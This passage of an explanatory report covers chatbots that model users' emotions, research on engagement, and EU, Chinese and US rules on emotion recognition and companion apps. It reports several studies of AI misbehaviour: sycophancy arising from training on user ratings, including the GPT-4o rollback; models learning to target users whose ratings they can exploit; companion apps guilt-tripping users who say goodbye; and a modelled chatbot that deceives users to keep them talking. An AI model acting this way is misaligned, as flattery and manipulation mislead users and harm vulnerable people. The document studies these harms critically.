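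The users in these experiments were language models, and Williams and colleagues consider such exploitable ratings plausible for only a minority of real people. They also used fairly small models, although they found similar problems in one with 27 billion parameters. The experiments are good evidence that training on ratings can lead a model to target users whose ratings it can exploit, but they can't show how much this happens in commercial assistants. The researchers add that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them as individuals.

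### How GPT-4o drifted

A company can also reward flattery without trying to keep people talking. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

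OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its early assessment, the company said each change had looked beneficial, but together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone would favour the honest reply. But if the main reward counts for 70% of the total and ratings for 30%, the honest reply scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.76, so training favours flattery.

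OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the positive results. Its live trials measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one partly measured the same approval that the new reward had encouraged, which made it poorly suited to detecting flattery.

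These accounts describe drift, because OpenAI doesn't say it was aiming for longer sessions. OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimised for well-being, similarly criticises training on preferences from single sessions, which it says favours immediate comfort over longer-term outcomes.

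Looking further ahead won't remove flattery that people keep enjoying, though it should help with flattery they soon regret. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that approved of their behaviour. The agreement result for Ash is consistent with this. A company that trained its assistant on return visits instead of ratings might therefore still make it sycophantic.

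### Chatbots that won't let people leave

A user who says goodbye is telling the app they intend to leave, so it doesn't need an affect detector to find out. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps respond. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps.

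On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Most often, they suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, used none of these tactics, so a companion chatbot can work without them.

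The audit doesn't show why the chatbots replied this way. Training for longer sessions could produce clinging replies, but so could a designer's instructions or a model's imitation of needy characters in fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of these replies among the five apps, although two years earlier its researchers had described choosing replies to make conversations longer.

The effect on users is clearer. In an experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, then said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

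| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| It demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| The user is leaving already? | 0.98 | 43 |
| It exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Hinting at one more thing to say increased the number of further messages more than 14-fold, mostly by making people curious. Anger helped explain why people replied to the manipulative messages, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, people said again that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. A log that counted messages would record these attempts to leave as engagement.

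The participants were paid and the researchers told them when to say goodbye, so the effect may differ for people who have their own reasons to leave. In another experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. A company that rewarded longer conversations would favour these replies, but it might not if it rewarded use over several months instead.

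### Long conversations and false beliefs

Over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, some people have come to believe that they have made a great scientific discovery or that the chatbot is conscious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming that the chatbot was sentient.

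After a user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

This could mean that romantic replies keep people talking, but the study shows only a correlation. Someone already attached to a chatbot is more likely both to declare love and to stay for hours. Long conversations also leave more time for romance to develop. The researchers adjusted for each message's relative position in the conversation, but a message halfway through a long conversation still has more messages after it than one halfway through a short conversation. Their result may therefore mostly show that romantic messages occur in long conversations.

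The findings are even harder to generalise because all 19 people had reported harm, and the study had no comparison group of people who had similar conversations without coming to harm. The model's labels agreed only moderately with human readers' labels. A developer could test the causal claim by randomly assigning some users a version that declines romance and comparing how long each group stays, although this would be ethically difficult if the developer expected the other version to do harm.

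*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether even careful thinkers can talk themselves into a false belief this way. It simulates a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She starts undecided about a question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion with a probability that matches her current belief, and the chatbot replies with one of two pieces of evidence. A sycophantic reply is whichever one best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.

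Each piece of evidence changes the simulated user's odds by a factor of 1.5. If she trusts the chatbot, she becomes 99% sure of the false belief once she has seen 12 more pieces of evidence for it than against it. This happened in half of the simulated conversations when every reply was sycophantic, and almost never when the chatbot was impartial. When 10% of replies were sycophantic, the risk was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

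Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Each true piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false belief. If the user voices that belief, a chatbot that can choose between two pieces will find at least one that supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she voices the true belief, she hears evidence for the false one only when both pieces support it, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²).

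If q is her confidence in the false belief, the chance that the next piece of evidence supports it is 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q), which exceeds one half once q is above about 71%. Beyond that point, true statements move her further from the truth on average, because she keeps voicing the false belief and the chatbot keeps selecting evidence for it.

Warning her about sycophancy also helped, because she could then estimate how sycophantic the chatbot was and discount its replies. She noticed the sycophancy most easily when the chatbot flattered her constantly. But even with the warning and a chatbot that told only the truth, the risk remained higher than with an impartial chatbot if at least 20% of replies were sycophantic.

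The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, whereas a real person can ask a friend or read a newspaper. The model shows that a spiral doesn't require faulty reasoning, but it can't be used to estimate how common spirals are. The simulated chatbot only supports whatever the user said last, as training on approval might teach it to do, and has no plan to deceive anyone.

### A chatbot that exaggerates how much people need it

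A chatbot that profits from conversation has an incentive to make people think they need support. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models this with a user who is in either a bad emotional state, in which talking helps, or a good one, in which it doesn't. The chatbot observes the state, but the user knows only that bad states occur with probability p. The user stays to talk if they think the chance that they are in a bad state is at least x.

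The chatbot always says "you need to talk" when the state is bad. It also says so in a share of good states, which the paper writes as τ<sub>G</sub>. By Bayes' rule, a user who hears the message has a chance of being in a bad state of

p / (p + (1 − p)τ<sub>G</sub>).

The user stays only if this is at least x. The chatbot can therefore raise τ<sub>G</sub> until the two are equal, which gives

τ<sub>G</sub> = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − x) / x].

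With p = 0.3 and x = 0.5, τ<sub>G</sub> is about 0.43. Out of 100 users, the chatbot tells all 30 in a bad state that they need to talk, and it tells 30 of the 70 in a good state the same thing. The message is right half the time, which is just often enough for people to act on it. As a result, 60% (p/x) of users stay, twice as many as with a truthful chatbot.

Users in the model know exactly how often the chatbot misleads them, but it can still persuade them to stay because its messages contain some real information. A chatbot that couldn't detect the user's state would have no influence, since its message would be the same in every state and give the user no reason to stay. A better user model can therefore give a chatbot more power to mislead as well as to help. Real users who trusted the chatbot completely would be easier to mislead, because they would stay whenever it told them to.

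Pahuja and colleagues conclude that this deception doesn't reduce the user's payoff, but only because they compare it with a chatbot that sends no useful messages. In their model, the user earns 1 − x for talking in a bad state, x for leaving in a good one, and nothing otherwise. Working out the averages for p = 0.3 and x = 0.5 gives a less favourable picture:

| What the chatbot does | Users who stay | User's average payoff |
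|---|---:|---:|
| Sends no messages | 0% | 0.35 |
| Always tells the truth | 30% | 0.50 |
| Misleads as often as it can | 60% | 0.35 |
| Misleads users who have some sense of their own state | 43% | 0.44 |

Deception takes away everything the user would have gained from a truthful chatbot.

In the last row, users have their own impression of how they feel, which is right 70% of the time. To still convince those who feel fine, the chatbot has to multiply τ<sub>G</sub> by 0.3/0.7, which lowers it to about 0.18. The share who stay is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.18, or about 43%. The paper's simplified formula would give 26%, which is less than the share who stay with a truthful chatbot, so the simplification must be wrong. The paper's broader point still holds, because people who know their own state better are harder to mislead.

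### When more use helps

Some products help only the people who use them. Reddig, Gupta and colleagues, in *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?*, studied an optional algebra tutor at a technical college in Georgia, where many students have jobs and families. Earlier students had found its long lists of steps overwhelming. The researchers randomly assigned 110 students to a version that showed every step, one that hid steps it estimated the student had mastered, or one that showed only an answer box and revealed steps on request.

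Students who could request steps finished about 240 more problems than those who saw every step, and their course grades were about 9.6 percentage points higher. The researchers attributed about 28% of the grade gain to the extra problems. This is the best evidence here that greater use can benefit people, but the estimate is very imprecise (95% interval −1% to 137%). By the central estimate, most of the gain came from something else, such as practising in a format closer to the exam.

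The researchers randomised only the version of the tutor, not the number of problems students did. A problem with one box is quicker to finish than one with twenty, so doing 240 more problems doesn't mean proportionally more practice. The version that relied on a model of the student didn't significantly raise grades or the number of problems done. A simpler screen and control over the help they got kept students practising, and these features carry little risk of manipulation.

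Regular use may also help people in distress. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of Ash, the number of active days, sessions and minutes predicted psychological improvement more consistently than the number of messages. The study suggests that encouraging people to return may do more good than lengthening their conversations. But people who are improving may find it easier to keep coming back, so the result doesn't show that persuading others to return would help them.

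### Telling useful engagement apart

Extra use serves the user if it helps with something they came to do, such as passing algebra or choosing a loan. A company can't learn this from its usage log alone. The algebra experiment could measure it because the course graded students. A mental health app could occasionally survey a random sample of users about their symptoms. A general assistant could ask some users a week later whether they finished what they set out to do, and whether they would rather have spent less time on it.

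The company would then need a randomised comparison between a version trained for engagement and one without that training. If people use the first version more but do no better at their own goals, the extra use probably benefits the company rather than them. The comparison should also include people who are lonely, distressed or otherwise easier to influence, because Williams and colleagues' results show that an average can hide harm to 2% of users.

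The user's own plans matter too. A daily reminder that a student asked for helps them carry out a plan, while a hint that makes someone stay after saying goodbye overrides their decision to leave. For the mortgage buyer, success might mean understanding the loan, signing it and never asking about amortization again. Training an assistant on return visits would count that as a failure unless the developer also rewarded it for finishing the job. The student's reminders should stop after the exam, even if they still bring the student back.

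## What does the user lose in privacy and control, and what do the rules allow?

Users lose some control over what they reveal when an assistant models their feelings. It can infer things they never meant to disclose, and they usually can't see or correct what it infers. The law only partly restricts this. The EU bans systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or typing rhythm at work and in education, but the ban doesn't appear to cover the words people type. China, by contrast, requires companion chatbots to act on signs of distress and dependence.

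A mortgage applicant who types their salary knows that the assistant has it. But if they ask three times about penalties for late payment, the assistant may infer that they are worried about money, and they may never find out that it did. They lose some privacy if the inference is right, since they might not want a lender to know about the worry. If it is wrong, the assistant might steer them towards smaller loans, and they can't object to an assumption they don't know about.

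### When a guess becomes a record

An inference that lasts only for the current conversation can do only limited harm. If the assistant wrongly infers that the buyer is anxious and explains the penalties a little too gently, the buyer gets one odd reply.

A stored note about a user's mood can outlast the mood and reach other people. Company staff might read it, an advertiser might pay to use it, or a thief might steal it. The note can also affect unrelated conversations. If the assistant noted in March that a user was distressed about a loan, it could still soften its criticism of their business plan in June.

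Storage also turns occasional errors into lasting ones. Suppose an assistant checks for confusion once per conversation, with a false-alarm rate of 30%, and saves a note the first time it detects any. If the errors are independent, someone who is never confused has a 97% chance of getting the note within ten conversations (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>). The note might then seem correct, because the assistant would simplify its answers, the user would ask for the missing detail, and the detector would count the extra questions as more confusion.

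A developer can avoid much of this by discarding the estimate when the conversation ends and saving only the user's explicit requests. The buyer would recognise a saved request for short answers as their own choice, but not a saved judgement that they find finance difficult.

### Letting students argue with the tutor

Some tutoring systems let students see the system's model of them, an approach called an open learner model. The simplest versions show each skill's estimated level as a bar. Others let students dispute the estimates.

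Susan Bull and Helen Pain described an early example, Mr Collins, in *Did I Say What I Think I Said, and Do You Agree with Me?* (1995). It taught English speakers where to put pronouns in Portuguese. The system recorded two confidence ratings for the student's grasp of a rule, the student's and its own. If the ratings differed, the student could ask the system to justify its rating or take a short test to change it.

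Evidence that open learner models improve learning is encouraging but mixed. *Enhancing Learning Outcomes through Self-Regulated Learning Support with an Open Learner Model* (2017), by Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven, describes two classroom experiments that tested one in an equation-solving tutor with 302 students aged about 12 to 14. In the first, smaller experiment, students with the open model learned more. In the second, they learned more only if they also had some choice over which problems to work on. The tutor also prompted students to assess themselves, so part of the benefit may have come from that reflection rather than from seeing the system's estimates.

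Extending this to feelings is harder. A student who insists that they understand a rule can prove it by applying it, but if the system estimates that a student is bored and the student denies it, no similar test can show which is right. Observers and students also often disagree about boredom. An assistant should probably accept the user's word. It would sometimes be wrong, because people hide confusion, but the user would keep control over how it treats them.

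### A dashboard for a chatbot

Chen and colleagues brought a similar idea to chatbots with TalkTuner, a dashboard beside the chat window. It shows the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence level for each. A user can correct an estimate by "pinning" it, which changes the model's internal state and produces a new answer.

The researchers asked 19 people to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each person used an ordinary chatbot for one task, a version that displayed the estimates for another, and a version that also had controls for the third. Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.00). Some had not known that a chatbot could form an impression of them.

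Five participants also said that seeing the estimates was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, including some who feared that advertisers would use the information. One participant pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to correct an estimate by marking themselves as poor.

The controls let participants see behaviour they would otherwise have missed. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then moved his socioeconomic status setting towards low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A fourth participant, a woman, also got better answers this way and said it made her sad that the settings that produced them did not match who she was.

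After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. The 19 participants were 11 women and 8 men, all with degrees and probably all between 18 and 64, so a program that guessed "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have scored about 86%. Accuracy over the whole conversation was lower for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%), but with so few participants the gap could easily be chance.

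A wrong estimate can still be worth showing if it affects the answers. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. He could then correct the classification instead of objecting to each suggestion.

TalkTuner modelled fairly stable traits, and its participants mostly came from science or technology, so we can't tell from the study how the public would react to a display of moods. A mood display would change constantly and might affect the mood it measured. A mildly impatient person may become more impatient on reading that they are 80% frustrated. A developer could instead show a mood estimate only when it changes the answer, for example with the line "I've kept this simple because you seemed unsure" and a button to undo the change.

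### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a dashboard like this, but Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, justify the ban by citing the power that employers and schools have over people and doubts about whether the technology works.

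The wording of the ban doesn't mention how a system infers emotions. But another article defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission reads the ban as having the same limit. Its reading produces these results for a system that infers emotions:

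| What the system analyses | At work or in education | With a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Typed words | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Typing rhythm | Banned | Outside the ban, but high-risk |
| Voice, face or posture | Banned | Outside the ban, but high-risk |

"High-risk" systems are legal but must meet extra requirements. A system that analyses only typed words isn't an emotion recognition system under the Act's definition, so the extra requirements for emotion recognition systems also don't apply to it.

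The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could still decide that the ban covers text. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis concerns the tone of an article. An employer that estimated each worker's mood from months of chat messages would intrude much further into their lives.

Several tutors that researchers have tested would probably be illegal in EU schools today. The webcam detectors in Physics Playground inferred boredom and frustration from students' faces, ITSPOKE inferred disengagement partly from the sound of their voices, and GazeTutor tracked their eyes. The Commission allows eye tracking to catch cheating in online exams, but lists inferring students' interest and attention as a banned use. Detectors that use only answers and hint requests are probably legal, but the ban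 would cover them if they also used typing rhythm.

The Commission doesn't mention confusion, but it interprets "emotions" broadly enough to include employees' boredom, though not physical states such as pain and fatigue. Confusion is closer to boredom than to fatigue, so a school that detected it from faces would be taking a legal risk. The Commission also includes intentions, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that the ban seems to leave them out.

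Whether emotion recognition is legal can depend more on where it is used than on the technology. At home, people can legally use a language-learning app that recognises their emotions, but a school can't require its students to use it. A call centre can analyse its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees'.

The exceptions are narrow. The Commission would allow emotion recognition that helps an autistic student, for instance, but not a system that looks for burnout or depression among staff. An employer can measure boredom only where a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, as with heavy machinery, and can't use the data to judge performance. A call centre can let employees practise with an emotion detector if the results never reach human resources or affect their jobs.

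### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the emotion ban or to the definitions of biometric data and emotion recognition. The law adds two bans, one on sexual images of people who have not consented and one on child sexual abuse material.

The amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which now apply to emotion recognition from 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. But the European Commission says organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it since 2 August 2026. A customer talking to a voice assistant should therefore be told that it is analysing their emotions, but the notice need not include the assistant's conclusions.

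Other parts of EU law still apply to assistants that read only text. The AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that keeps someone talking for another minute by making them feel guilty about leaving probably doesn't meet that test. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but this doesn't obviously cover someone who is lonely or upset for an evening.

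The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people rights to see, correct and delete their personal data. These rights apply fairly well to a saved note that the buyer is anxious about money, but they are hard to apply to a pattern inside a neural network that lasts for one reply. This is another reason to treat records more strictly than temporary inferences.

### Rules that require companies to notice

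China's rules for human-like AI services, issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or emotional support, by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. The full text is available in Japanese translation as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published draft rules covering human-like products that interact emotionally with people, even if the interaction doesn't continue over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether this meant only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as these don't involve continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that only explains mortgages is therefore exempt, but it may lose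 that exemption if it also comforts the same person every evening.

Providers of the covered services have to respond to several kinds of trouble:

- If a user shows extreme mood swings, the service must promptly produce calming content and encourage them to seek help.
- If a user is clearly in a life-threatening crisis, or facing a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact.
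- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the service must remind them prominently that they are talking to AI.

The text says what to do once a provider discovers such a state and also requires providers to identify safety risks promptly while protecting privacy. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, describes this simply as a requirement to detect emotional distress.

Providers need more personal data to notice and act on distress. They must ask users for their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact, which an anonymous service would not need. Users can copy or delete their chat history, but deleting a chat can't undo a message already sent to a guardian or emergency contact. Providers generally need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from chats.

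Such messages could often be mistaken because crises are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve a life-threatening crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. The requirement that a crisis be clearly shown should keep most of the false alarms from reaching a family, but a provider that fears punishment may not wait for clear signs. A person could review each alarm first, but then a stranger would read the conversation.

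Other Chinese rules don't require the service to guess how users feel. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, it must stop promptly and can't prolong the conversation, which would outlaw the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps. Providers also can't make it a goal of the service to foster dependence or replace human company. This rule covers training and design, so it applies even if no detector exists.

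The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or refusal to make corrections, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. Authorities can also order a provider to shut the service down, which would worry a large company much more.

### American laws and lawsuits

US state laws on chatbots focus on suicide and self-harm. Xin Yanyan (2026) compares Chinese and American approaches in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and argues that the laws in New York and California otherwise let users decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot. Xin argues that China instead treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people.

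California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. New York requires companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to give regular reminders to users of any age.

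These laws rely mainly on what users express, so they call for less guesswork than a rule about dependence. But they will miss people who never mention what they are going through. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that a range of other states have passed similar laws.

Courts may set further limits. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages. No court has ruled on the allegations.

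The suits could still change what companies do, because a company accused of failing to notice a user's distress has a reason to monitor all its users more closely and to keep records proving that it did.

### Can a company both notice and not look?

The European and Chinese rules conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly apply in different places. A companion app that looks for distress only in typed words could satisfy China's rules without breaking the EU's emotion ban. The rules could conflict if an employer with staff in both places offers them a voice companion. China's rules might require it to act on extreme mood swings, while the EU would ban it from inferring employees' emotions from their voices. The EU's safety exception might cover a threat to someone's life, but not general wellbeing.

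Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that China's rules identify vulnerable people too crudely, and propose taking users' mental state into account. This could protect vulnerable adults whom an age limit would miss. But to find them, a provider would have to assess the mental state of all its users, and a company could use the resulting list of vulnerable users to exploit them.

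Lawmakers can reduce this danger by regulating what companies do with an inference. They could let an AI companion recognise a suicidal message and respond to it, but forbid the company to keep the inference, sell it or use it to train for longer conversations. China's rules partly do this, since they require intervention and limit sharing and training.

### What developers promise

Developers also publish their own rules, which cover more everyday situations than the law does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should not try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about someone's wellbeing is.

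The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on Claude can be acceptable unless they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Claude therefore has to infer what a person would want on reflection, which is much more ambitious than inferring whether they are confused.

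OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, discouraged language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, honesty and care. Under the new version, models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of it. That favours asking the mortgage buyer how much detail they want over guessing from their tone. The new version also leaves more to the model's judgement, because OpenAI thinks capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

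Both documents describe intended behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls OpenAI's document a formal framework for model behaviour, but we can't tell from a framework whether a model follows it.

### What an outsider can check

Outside researchers can test how an assistant behaves by saying goodbye to it hundreds of times and counting the replies that try to keep them talking, or by sending the same question with and without signs of distress and comparing the answers. Users can view their saved memories and, in the EU, request the personal data a company holds about them.

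Outsiders have a much harder time checking what a company rewards in training. A company could keep a promise not to optimise for engagement and still reward thumbs-up ratings with a similar effect, and only someone who can see the reward and the results of live tests could detect this. Researchers can examine the internal state of an open-weight model, as Chen and colleagues did, but not that of a closed one.

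Some laws will require providers to report a little more. From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. In China, providers with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must give the authorities a safety assessment that covers how they identify crises and how long people use the service. Crisis referral counts would be more useful if operators also reported how many referrals were mistaken, but even then they would not show how many people in crisis the system missed.
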